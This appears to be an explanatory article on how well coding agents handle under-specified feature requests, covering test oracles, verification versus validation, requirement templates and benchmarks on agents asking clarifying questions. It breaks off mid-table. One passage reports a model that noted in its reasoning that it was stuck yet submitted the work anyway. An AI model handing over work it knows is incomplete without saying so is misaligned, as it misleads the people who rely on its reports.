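# Specification Quality and Verifiability in Feature Development by AI Coding Agents

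## What it means to specify a feature and to check it

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a software task over many steps. People use coding agents to fix faults in existing programs and to build features, meaning things the program could not do before. Someone who requests a feature writes down part of what they want and later has to decide whether the delivered code is what they asked for. Specification quality is how much the written request settles and how clearly it does so. Verifiability is whether a person or a program can establish that the code does what the request requires. Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineers, who worked on both problems for decades before language models wrote any code.

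The owner of a web shop might type one sentence to an agent: "Let users export their orders as CSV." CSV (comma-separated values) is a plain-text format for tables in which each line is a row and commas separate the fields. Any spreadsheet program can open it.

### What the agent does with the request

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes agents that turn a brief prompt into whole functions, modules and systems by planning, writing code, running tests and starting over, often unsupervised. For the export, an agent might first search the code for the place where the shop stores orders and the page that lists them. It would then add a function that turns orders into lines of text, an address from which the browser can fetch the file, and a button. It would run the project's existing tests, perhaps write a few new ones, and edit again when something fails. It would then hand over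 the changed files with a work report, its own account of what it changed, checked and finished.

To write working code, the agent also had to settle several questions that the owner never raised, such as whether the file has one row per order or one per item bought, whether it includes cancelled orders, and whether it covers all years or the last thirty days. Piskala (2026) gives a similar example in *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide to treating the written specification rather than the code as the primary product. The request "Add photo sharing to my app" leaves open the image format, permissions, size limits, storage location and whether to compress the images.

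Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He says a human developer closes it through domain knowledge and conversation, while a language model relies on statistical pattern-matching against its training data. This contrast is probably overstated, since an agent can look for hints in the surrounding code and, in some set-ups, ask questions. When it does not ask, the owner learns of its choices only by looking at the result.

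### Why a feature is harder to check than a bug fix

Suppose the owner had instead reported a bug: "The order total leaves out shipping." The correct behaviour more or less follows from this description of the wrong one. A developer can write a test that fails on the old code and should pass on the new. Everything else in the shop should work as before, so the developer can check it against the old version.

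A test needs an input and an oracle, which supplies the correct result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from sequences of inputs and observed responses to true or false, which means it may give no verdict on some sequences. The oracle problem is the difficulty of distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be wrong. By 2015, researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, with considerable success, but none of those advances supplied the expected outputs.

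The survey's notation makes the difference between fixing and adding quite exact. Write $D_i$ for the oracle of version $i$ of a program. A correction leaves the desired behaviour as it was, so the old oracle carries over:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i$$

A new feature needs an addition:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \Delta D$$

In the web shop, $D_i$ includes all the existing tests, but none of them involves a CSV file, so an agent could pass them all and still export incorrect data. $\Delta D$ must come from a source other than the old program, and so far the owner has supplied only one sentence.

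The difference is one of degree. Bug reports can be vague too, and Barr and colleagues point out that a correction may fail to fix the fault or may break something else. They treat changed requirements, where new behaviour contradicts old, as a third case. Suppose the orders page already has a Download button that produces a PDF, and the CSV file is to replace the PDF. Then $\Delta D$ overrides $D_i$ for that button, and an existing test that checks for a PDF is now wrong. So when an old test fails after the agent's change, the failure alone does not show whether the agent broke something or the test is out of date.

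Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where $\Delta D$ might come from. Of these, 317 cover oracles taken from formal specifications, and 245 cover oracles derived from other artefacts, such as documentation or a previous version. Another 76 cover implicit oracles, which catch faults like crashes that would be wrong in almost any program. The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle.

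For the export, an implicit oracle would catch little besides a crash. A derived oracle could use a metamorphic relation, which must hold between several runs of the same program. For example, after one more order, a second export should contain the old rows plus those of the new order. Nobody has to write out the correct file for this check. But the relation holds whether the file has one row per order or one row per item, so it can't show which is right, and that is the question the owner is most likely to care about. Tests that the agent writes for itself have the same weakness, because an agent that settled on one row per order will test for that. The remaining oracle is the human, who may know of expectations and conventions that nobody wrote down.

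### Three sets of programs

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, treat what a user wants as a set of programs and what the user's description permits as another. With a third set for the checks, the picture covers most of what can go wrong. Among all the programs that the agent could write, let

- $U$ be those that the owner would accept. This is the intent: what the person asking wants, including what they did not write down.
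- $S$ be those that the specification permits. A specification is the written statement of what the software must do, in any form from a one-line request to a formal contract.
- $C$ be those that pass the checks. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an implementation, such as a test, a proof, a model acting as judge or a human review.

The user's intent, $U$, is a set of programs because many programs would usually satisfy the user. In an example from Councilman and colleagues, a user wants to copy a code repository with git. If git is already on the machine, a program that installs it again does needless work but no harm. Councilman and colleagues call a program correct if and only if it belongs to $U$, but $U$ is the only set whose membership no tool can test, because it exists only in the user's head. It may also be undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle membership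 for every program.

Ideally the three sets coincide. The ways in which they fail to coincide have names.

A task is *under-specified* when $S$ contains programs outside $U$, meaning that the written description permits results that the person asking would reject. Suppose the shop's customers are small businesses, and the owner wants them to have a file for their accountants, with one row per item and its tax rate. The agent delivers a file with one row per order and the total. The sentence permits this because it is a CSV file of the customer's orders, but it is useless to the accountants.

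Omission and ambiguity can both cause this. Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", which could mean turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or into [1, 3, 4]. Writing more does not necessarily help. Piskala expands the photo request into four sentences about formats, size, storage, deletion and resizing, and holds that this gives the model enough information to match intent. But none of the four specifies who may see a photo, which seems to be the main point of photo sharing.

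A *false acceptance* occurs when $C$ contains programs outside $S$, meaning that a check passes an implementation that violates the specification. Suppose a test creates one customer with three orders, triggers the export and counts three rows. An implementation that exports every order in the database will pass, because the test database holds no other customer's orders. In the live shop, it would give each customer everyone's orders, although the request was for "their" orders.

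A *false rejection* is the opposite error. $S$ contains programs outside $C$, so a check rejects an implementation that the specification permits. For example, a test might compare the agent's output file character by character with that of a reference implementation, an existing solution used as the model of correct behaviour though others may be equally correct. If the reference file has a column headed "Order ID" and the agent's file has "Order number", the test fails, even though the request did not specify the headings. Hidden tests grade the agent's work but are not visible to it while it works, so it cannot adapt to them.

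Both kinds of error are defined relative to the specification, not the intent behind it. If the file with one row per order passes an accurate test, the fault lies in the specification's text, which was too loose. More tests written from the same sentence will not restore the missing tax rates, so somebody has to ask the owner what was intended.

Researchers use "sound" and "complete" to mean free of one of the two errors, but they disagree on which term rules out which error. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Lahiri reverses the terms, calling a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementation, and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid the confusion. Barr and colleagues note that test oracles cannot, in general, be both sound and complete,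 so it is hard to eliminate both errors together.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the code meets the specification (whether the program lies in $S$). Validation checks whether the specification is what the user wanted (how well $S$ matches $U$). The export with one row per order passes verification but fails validation. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the distinction in two questions, "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification, which appear in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

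Writers use "verification" and "validation" differently, so it helps to check what each writer is comparing. The international requirements standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines requirements validation as confirming that the requirements "define the right system as intended by the stakeholders". It uses "requirements verification" for checking whether the requirements are well-formed, which can happen before any code exists. Piskala calls the phase in which a team checks the code against the specification "validate", though most engineers would call that verification. In the International Council on Systems Engineering's (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), engineers verify a finished system against its requirements and validate it against the needs behind them.

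Machines can do much of the verifying once a specification is precise enough, but validation depends on the user. Lahiri, who argues for translating informal intent into checkable specifications, concedes that a specification has no oracle except the user. Councilman and colleagues regard this as a property of the problem rather than a design choice, and they propose reducing the user's share of the work. When a program satisfies the specification, a tool would identify behavior that the specification doesn't require and describe it to the user in plain terms. For the export, it might report that there is one row per order, that cancelled orders are included, and that times are in UTC. An owner who never thought to write "one row per item" has a fair chance of noticing that "one row per order" is wrong.

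A specification can also be too narrow. Councilman and colleagues assume that the description is a good one, so that $S$ contains all of $U$ and the only problem is what $S$ contains beyond $U$. "As CSV" may break that assumption. Perhaps the owner only wanted a file that opens in a spreadsheet, and an Excel workbook would have served as well or better. INCOSE's advice against stating an implementation in a requirement without a rationale fits this case. Verification would not reveal the problem, because a check that follows the sentence faithfully will reject the workbook.

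### What engineers ask of a single requirement

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions, and it has a clause on the characteristics of individual requirements. Modern Requirements, a software vendor, counts nine characteristics in the standard. INCOSE also defines nine, which the table below applies to the owner's sentence.

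| Quality | What INCOSE asks | "Let users export their orders as CSV" |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | A need or a higher-level requirement calls for it | Unclear, since the sentence names no need |
| Appropriate | The amount of detail suits the level of the thing it describes | Fine for a product plan, thin for a programmer |
| Unambiguous | All intended readers can interpret it in only one way | No: rows could be orders or items |
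| Complete | It describes enough to meet the need | No: columns, period and cancelled orders are open |
| Singular | It states one capability, characteristic, constraint or quality factor | Yes |
| Feasible | The team can realise it within limits such as cost, time, technology and law, at acceptable risk | Probably, though a customer with a million orders may strain the server |
| Verifiable | Its wording allows verification to the approving authority's satisfaction | In part: anyone can see that a CSV file arrives, but not that it is the right one |
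| Correct | It accurately represents the need it came from | Only the owner can tell |
| Conforming | It follows an approved pattern and style | Depends on the team's template |

Most of these map onto the three sets. Ambiguity and incompleteness make $S$ larger than $U$, and verifiability determines whether anyone can build checks that make $C$ resemble $S$. Correctness means the same thing as validation. The definition of "verifiable" also leaves room for judgment, because it depends on satisfying whoever approves the work. Two minutes with a spreadsheet may convince a shop owner that a requirement is met, but not an auditor.

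### Acceptance criteria and the definition of done

Teams usually write a feature's acceptance criteria separately from the conditions that all work must meet to count as finished. An acceptance criterion is a condition on the feature's observable behaviour that must hold before the person who requested the feature accepts it. For the export, one criterion could be that a customer with two three-item orders receives a file with a header and six rows. Another could be that no row belongs to a different customer.

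A definition of done is a list of conditions that any piece of work must meet before it counts as finished. The term comes from Scrum, a framework in which a small team delivers software in cycles of a month or less. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) calls it "a formal description of the state of the Increment" when that Increment meets "the quality measures required for the product". An Increment is a usable step towards the product's goal. If an item falls short of the definition, the team cannot release it or present it at the review near the end of the cycle, and the item goes back on the list of pending work. If an organisation has a common definition, every team must follow it as a minimum.

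In the web shop, the definition of done might require that all existing tests pass, that a second person has read the change and that the help pages describe it. Nothing in that list is specific to CSV, so the owner could use it for the next feature too. The export with one row per order could meet this definition of done and still fail the six-row criterion. An export that produces a correct file could also reach customers without anyone having reviewed the code. If the owner only tells the agent to stop when the tests pass, the agent has one item of a definition of done and no acceptance criterion until somebody writes tests for the export.

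## What agents do when a task is under-specified

The shop owner's request, "Let users export their orders as CSV", leaves at least seven choices to whoever builds the export.

| Open choice | Plausible readings | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose orders | The customer's own, or all orders from the same company account | The shop's existing access rules |
| Date range | Every year, or the last thirty days | The owner |
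| Time zone | UTC, the shop's or the customer's | The existing orders page |
| Cancelled orders | Left out, included, or included and marked | The owner |
| Columns | Order number and total, or one row per item with its tax rate | The owner |
| Delimiter | A comma, or the semicolon that Excel expects in much of Europe | The customers' regional settings |
| Size limit | None, or a cap that protects the server | The server's configuration |

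A wrong choice in any row can make the file wrong for some users. For example, if the file uses UTC dates, an order placed in New York late on 31 December is dated January and falls in the wrong tax year.

Suppose an agent guesses each choice rightly 90% of the time, and suppose the guesses are independent, so that getting one right makes the others neither more nor less likely to be right. The probability that all seven are right is

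$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

If its guesses are independent, an agent that guesses each detail correctly 90% of the time gets the whole export right slightly less than half the time. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 90%. Real guesses are also seldom independent. An agent that copies the columns, time zone and treatment of cancelled orders from an existing PDF download will tend to get all three right or all three wrong, which makes a fully correct export more likely for the same average accuracy. Still, this is how an agent can seem competent on each detail but often get the whole export wrong. For a 90% chance of a fully correct export, each independent guess would have to be right about 98.5% of the time.

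### Guessing, looking it up and asking

When a task leaves a choice open, an agent can guess without telling the user, infer the answer from the repository, or ask.

An agent's guess may go unnoticed until after customers have sent the file to their accountants. Reviewers have difficulty catching it earlier because they usually read a list of the lines that the agent added and removed. If the agent left out cancelled orders, one line may filter them, but nothing marks it as the agent's own decision. If the agent never converted the time zone, the list has no line to show it. Automatic grading doesn't reveal guesses either. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that makes a lucky guess about a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked.

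Inferring missing details from the repository takes computing time but doesn't require interrupting the user. However, the repository reflects decisions people made for earlier features, which may not suit the new one. For example, if an existing PDF download omits tax rates because customers only wanted a receipt, an agent that copies its columns will also omit tax rates from a new feature that needs them.

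By asking, an agent can learn what the owner knows but never wrote down. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: the question interrupts a person, the work waits for the reply, and too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent.

### Finding requirements in the project

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real exchanges between users and coding agents, to estimate how often an agent could have found the missing requirements by itself. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted requirements that later turned out to be necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added in later messages from the project, but the rest had to come from the user.

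The running example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge people twice. Asking the user would not help much, because the user doesn't know what the logs contain.

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks that are under-specified. Each task has five requirements. A simulated user knows only some of the requirements, but an agent can discover all of them from the code, the records or the program's behaviour. The opening instruction never covers more than two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none.

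The eight strongest models met all five requirements on their first submission in 61% to 83% of tasks when given the complete specification. With the partial instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol's, for instance, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The gap between instruction and requirements is probably much wider in these tasks than in everyday requests, so these results don't predict how much success would fall in ordinary work.

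The agents often failed despite having the information they needed. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed episodes and concluded that the agent had mishandled evidence in 72 of them. In 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own and kept to it across submissions. In 21, it ran the program on recorded data but made no edit after the output showed the violation.

The simulated user reported problems after each submission, and the models fixed 37% to 59% of the reported requirements by the next submission. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the user reported them. The most common failure was fixing the reported instance but not the underlying rule. For example, if an owner complained about the New York order, a model might fix the problem for New York but not for Sydney.

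Liu and colleagues varied the agents' standing instructions. Agents told to treat the request as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first submission than agents told to follow it literally. The advice would help less in practice, because few real prompts forbid an agent to infer anything. Adding a separate planning phase did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested with it. Two did worse, often because the agent stopped exploring too early and planned only part of the task.

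### What missing information costs

A more direct way to price missing information is to take a task that agents can already do and remove part of the description. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues automated this. A language model splits a task description into segments and labels each one as a goal (what to produce), a constraint (rules and thresholds), an input (where the data are) or context. It also gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go wrong without the segment, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover it. Together they give a priority for removal:

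$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

In a fully written version of the export request, the tax-rate column might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it a priority of 1. The delimiter might score 0.5 on both, giving it a priority of 0.25.

The model then removes one or two segments, and agents attempt the shortened task several times. Pu and colleagues call a removal outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if agents reliably fill the gap. They kept 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, where agents resolve issues in large code repositories; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external tools. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged across models.

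| Benchmark | Full description | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

These results don't show that missing information matters less for code, because Pu and colleagues chose the mix of removals. Half of those on MCP-Atlas are outcome-critical, against 31 of 100 on SWE-Bench Pro. Counting the best of three attempts also understates the damage, because an owner usually gets one export and can't tell whether it came from a successful attempt.

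Letting an agent ask questions helps only if it asks them. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its score stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Vague wording in a task can be worse than leaving the information out. Pu and colleagues compared ways of removing information from TheAgentCompany tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. The agent succeeded on 29.6% of the tasks when they deleted a segment, but on only 19.2% when they replaced it with a phrase like "the file" or "an appropriate color". Their explanation is that a missing segment may alert the agent that it lacks information, while a vague phrase encourages a confident assumption. This is one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that an owner who writes "with the usual columns" may be worse off than one who doesn't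 mention columns.

LHAW discards deletions that turn the task into a different but sensible one, though this kind of gap matters a good deal for features. Its example is a request for all users aged 18 to 34 that becomes a request for all users. The CSV request also reads as a complete task, and LHAW would probably discard it if every agent answered with one row per order. The losses in the table therefore come from gaps that an agent has some chance of noticing.

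Ambig-SWE is another 2026 benchmark that withholds information from GitHub issues. Liu and colleagues group it with benchmarks where the user knows every requirement and the agent can recover the missing ones by asking. Its lead researcher later worked with two colleagues to measure how much missing information lowers success on issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repository problems (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026). They had GPT-5 rewrite the issues to remove one to three kinds of information. On 700 of the rewritten issues, a mid-sized open model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information, such as a stack trace, had the strongest association with success, although the confidence intervals overlap. A new feature has no stack trace, so an agent building the CSV export lacks this kind of clue.

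### Asking before building

All of these benchmarks remove information from tasks with a known answer. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses requests that were already incomplete. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least US$4,000 in total. Li and colleagues left out design-heavy jobs, so the selection favours work that can be checked with tests.

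The agent receives the incomplete request and a starter project. It can inspect the files and question a simulated client, another language model with access to the complete requirements. A third model reviews each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. The agent can ask questions for any number of rounds, but it gets no more help once it decides to stop.

Li and colleagues then freeze what the agent has learned and start two separate runs from it. In one, the agent builds the software, and a task counts as passed only if every acceptance test passes. In the other, the agent answers questions about the requirements (512 across the 100 tasks), and a judge model scores each answer 1 if correct, 0.5 if partially correct and 0 if wrong or empty. The runs have to be separate because a question such as which cancellations qualify for a refund would alert the agent to a rule it had forgotten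 to ask about.

| Model | Tasks passed | Understanding score | Single requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
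| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

With 100 tasks, the share passed is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the order of neighbouring models means little. The last column gives a rough check on the multiplication at the start of this section. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of individual requirements, and a task has about five, so it would pass about 54% of tasks if failures were independent. It passed 67%, which means failures cluster, but a third of the clients would still have received software that missed at least one requirement.

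Across the nine models, the understanding score and the share of tasks passed have a correlation of 0.89. A more capable model is likely to do better on both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that understanding causes success. Li and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment on two of the cheaper models, in which they kept the model fixed and varied the information it had.

GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks with no client contact, 49% when it could ask questions first, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. All of these differences are well outside the statistical noise. Luna with complete requirements did slightly better than Astra did by asking, although the two may be level given the uncertainty. In the runs where both had to ask, Luna cost about ten cents a task and Astra $5.39. The comparison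 leaves out the cost of writing the complete requirements.

The figures for agents that had no contact with the client may be somewhat too low, because the tests use fixed commands, inputs and outputs, and an agent that can't ask about them might build the right behaviour behind the wrong command. This problem is less likely to explain the gap between agents that could ask questions and agents that had every requirement. Most of that gap seems to come from questions the agents never asked. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Once a requirement was fully disclosed, the agents seldom got it wrong. They answered incorrectly on about 3% to 6% of these requirements and only partially on about 2% to 15%.

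Agents can also understand a requirement and still fail to implement it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should raise an error, while a valid but empty history should return an empty result. But its code converted every input to a list before checking it, so an invalid empty dictionary became a valid empty list and raised no error. For each model, between 6% and 8% of all requirements had a correct answer but failing code. Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash also failed at least a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, so agents evidently miss some requirements they are given.

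### Knowing when to ask

SWE-Clar instructs the agent to clarify the task before starting, but in ordinary use an agent has to notice by itself that something is missing. HiL-Bench (Trinh et al.) tests this with 150 software tasks and 150 database-query tasks. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task: missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory statements. Without asking questions, models pass at most 5% of the tasks. They can question a simulated human through a tool, which returns the answer if the question targets a planted gap and otherwise returns only "irrelevant question".

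Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. Ask-F1 combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is low when an agent asks many irrelevant questions. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of about 14.5%.

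The four models passed 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information. When they had to ask for missing details, they passed 1.3% to 9.4%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest, and no model asked about more than 36% of those details. They passed more of the database queries, where Opus reached 39.3%.

The pass rates make the agents look worse than the recall figures do, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. With nearly four gaps per task, even an agent with an independent two-thirds chance of resolving each gap would resolve all of them in only about a fifth of tasks. But a recall of roughly a third is still poor, and the models fell short in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and proceeded on wrong beliefs. Opus sometimes did notice, but in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures,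 it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad, poorly aimed questions on the database tasks.

Training can help agents ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

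The evidence on when agents should ask questions appears mixed. Results from HiL-Bench seem to favour asking during the work, because many gaps only become visible once the agent explores. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's recall dropped from 61% to 11% when it had only the task text and no access to the database. But Li and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could ask at any point than when they could ask only before coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that when replies arrive in the middle of the work, agents confuse assumptions they have dropped with current requirements.

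These results are compatible, because the agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the project before they stopped asking. Together, the results favour exploring first, then asking, then building. The evidence is limited, though. One result comes from a single model and the other from two cheap ones, and stronger models might handle late answers better.

### Does specification quality matter most?

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, August 2026) is a good test of whether the quality of the request matters more than anything else about a task. The study used a dataset of about 51,000 tasks that one agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted up to eight times each. Al-Haque and Johnson could analyse 45,769 of them.

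They computed three groups of features. Patch features describe the reference solution, such as how many lines it deletes and how widely its edits are scattered. Repository features describe the project's size and folder structure. Prompt features describe the request's length, nested clauses, ambiguous pronouns, and chains of "and" and "or". They then trained a statistical model to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once. They report the model's accuracy as AUC, the probability that it ranks a random solved task above a random unsolved one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

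Prompt features alone gave an AUC of 0.599, compared with 0.846 for patch features and 0.839 for repository features. Adding prompt features to the patch and repository features raised the AUC only from 0.861 to 0.863, so the wording of the request added almost nothing to the prediction.

Tasks of medium difficulty are a partial exception. For 70% of these, at least one prompt feature was among the five that most influenced the prediction, compared with 27% of the easiest tasks and 7% of the hardest. This makes sense, since an agent can make a one-line fix from a clumsy description, and a clear description won't make a change scattered across a huge repository easy. Even in the middle group, the strongest prompt feature typically had less than half the influence of the strongest structural one.

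But Al-Haque and Johnson measured how a request is written, not how many decisions it leaves to the agent. "Let users export their orders as CSV" would do well on most of their prompt features because it is short, has no subordinate clause, and contains one pronoun with an obvious referent. Yet it leaves seven choices open, which none of the features count. Controlling for the reference patch may also hide some of the effect of missing information, because a large patch for a short request can mean that the request left things out. Benchmark prompts are sometimes under-specified, so some of the 32.5% of tasks that the agent never solved may be under-specified too. The results may not carry over to new features, because the sample consists of issues in mostly Python repositories, attempted by one agent.

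The removal experiments have the opposite limitation. Pu and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that agents could do with complete information, which excluded most of the structural difficulty. Their experiments show that missing requirements can make agents fail tasks they could otherwise do, but not how often missing requirements are the main obstacle across all tasks. SWE-Clar comes closest to a fair comparison, because Li and colleagues did not select tasks by whether agents could solve them. Complete requirements raised Luna's score by 69 points, and it still lost 25 points to the remaining difficulty. On this evidence, missing requirements were the larger problem for freelance jobs of that kind, and the specification's prose style is a minor problem nearly everywhere.

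### The case against asking

In the experiments so far, questions seem to have almost no downside because the simulated user answers immediately and usually has the right answer. A real owner may not be available to reply. If the owner starts the agent in the evening and it stops to ask about delimiters, the question waits until morning and a night's work is lost.

To study the trade-off between interrupting users and making progress, Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user on the MCP-Atlas tasks. When the user was described as being in a live session and waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and asking raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. When the user was described as a busy executive, the agent asked fewer than half as many questions (124), but the gain was still 16.7 points, about two-thirds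 as large. Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. A judge model found excessive questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

Users also may not know the answer to an agent's question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a question answerable if its answer is in the original issue but not in the shortened one. This is a proxy for what a real user knows, which may be more or less than they wrote down. By this measure, little more than a third of GPT-5's questions were answerable. Users can usually say which Python version they have, but not in what order the program's internal components run. Similarly, the shop owner can probably say whether accountants need tax rates, but not whether the server should build the file in memory or send it row by row.

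As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask fewer and better questions. The coding agent succeeded on 36.8% of 250 issues when CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, and on 35.6% when GPT-5 asked 5.1. It succeeded on 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the complete issue. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three issues, so its advantage is that it asks fewer questions. When CLARITI was trained without the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions.

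A user may also confidently give a wrong answer. Even the simulated clients in SWE-Clar, which had the complete requirements, got some replies wrong. The reviewing model sent back 561 of their 4,418 draft replies, and about 300 of those 561 contained errors. With a real owner, no such reviewer checks the answers before they reach the agent. In 10 of the 100 failures that Liu and colleagues audited, the agent implemented a user's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it.

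Some requirements surface late no matter what the agent asks. Li and colleagues found that, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the original Upwork conversations, which supports asking early. The other 31% came up later, perhaps because some clients only discovered what they wanted once they had seen something.

An agent can therefore save its questions for choices that the project doesn't settle and where a wrong guess would have serious consequences. For the export, it could look up the access rules, time zone, delimiter and size limit, and ask the owner one question about the columns. It would still have to guess the date range and how to handle cancelled orders. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of a correct export rises from 48% to 81%, on the optimistic assumption that everything the agent looked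 up or was told is correct. If the agent also lists the two guesses in its work report, the owner can correct them without searching the code.

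## Writing requirements that can be checked

Suppose the shop owner answers the agent's question about columns and corrects its two guesses. Customers will use the file for their tax returns, so each should be able to export their own orders for one calendar year, with one row per item and its tax rate. The file should leave out cancelled orders. The agent found the rest in the project: the orders page shows New York time, the shop's other files use commas, and the server sets no size limit. All seven choices now have an answer, but the answers are scattered across a chat and several files, and somebody still has to turn them into statements that a test can check.

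### From one sentence to acceptance criteria

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) is a set of five sentence templates for writing requirements in ordinary language. Mavin and colleagues (*Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*, 2009) designed it to address eight common problems, including ambiguity, complexity and vagueness, and tried it on an aero engine's control system. Glinz's university lecture *Requirements Engineering I* lists the templates. A plain "The system shall ..." states a requirement that always holds. "When" introduces an event, "If ... then" an unwanted situation, "While" a lasting state such as an aircraft being in flight, and "Where" an optional feature.

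In EARS form, the export needs five lines:

1. When a signed-in customer requests an export for a calendar year, the shop shall return a CSV file with a header and one row for each item in that customer's orders from that year.
2. The export shall show each item's tax rate in that item's row.
3. The export shall assign each order to a year by New York time.
4. If the shop cannot read all of the customer's orders for the year, then the shop shall show an error message and send no file.
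5. The export shall leave out cancelled orders.

Line 3 defines a boundary, line 4 a failure case, and line 5 an exclusion. The word "shall" marks an obligation. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer whose team marks obligations with "must" because a coding agent may treat "should" as optional.

Each line covers every customer and every year, while a test needs particular data. The Given/When/Then form supplies it: "Given" describes the starting situation, "When" the action, and "Then" the result that must follow. Piskala presents Gherkin, the usual notation for such scenarios, and tools such as Cucumber that run them as tests. Line 1 could become:

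```
Scenario: One row per item
  Given Ana has two orders from 2025 with three items each
  And Ben has one order from 2025
  When Ana exports her orders for 2025
  Then the file has a header and six rows
  And no row comes from Ben's order
```

This test fails if the agent writes one row per order or exports everyone's orders. The other four lines can use the same "When".

| Line | Given | Then | Mistake the test would catch |
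|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The shop charged 8.875% tax on one of Ana's items and none on another | The two rows show 8.875% and 0% | One average rate for the whole order |
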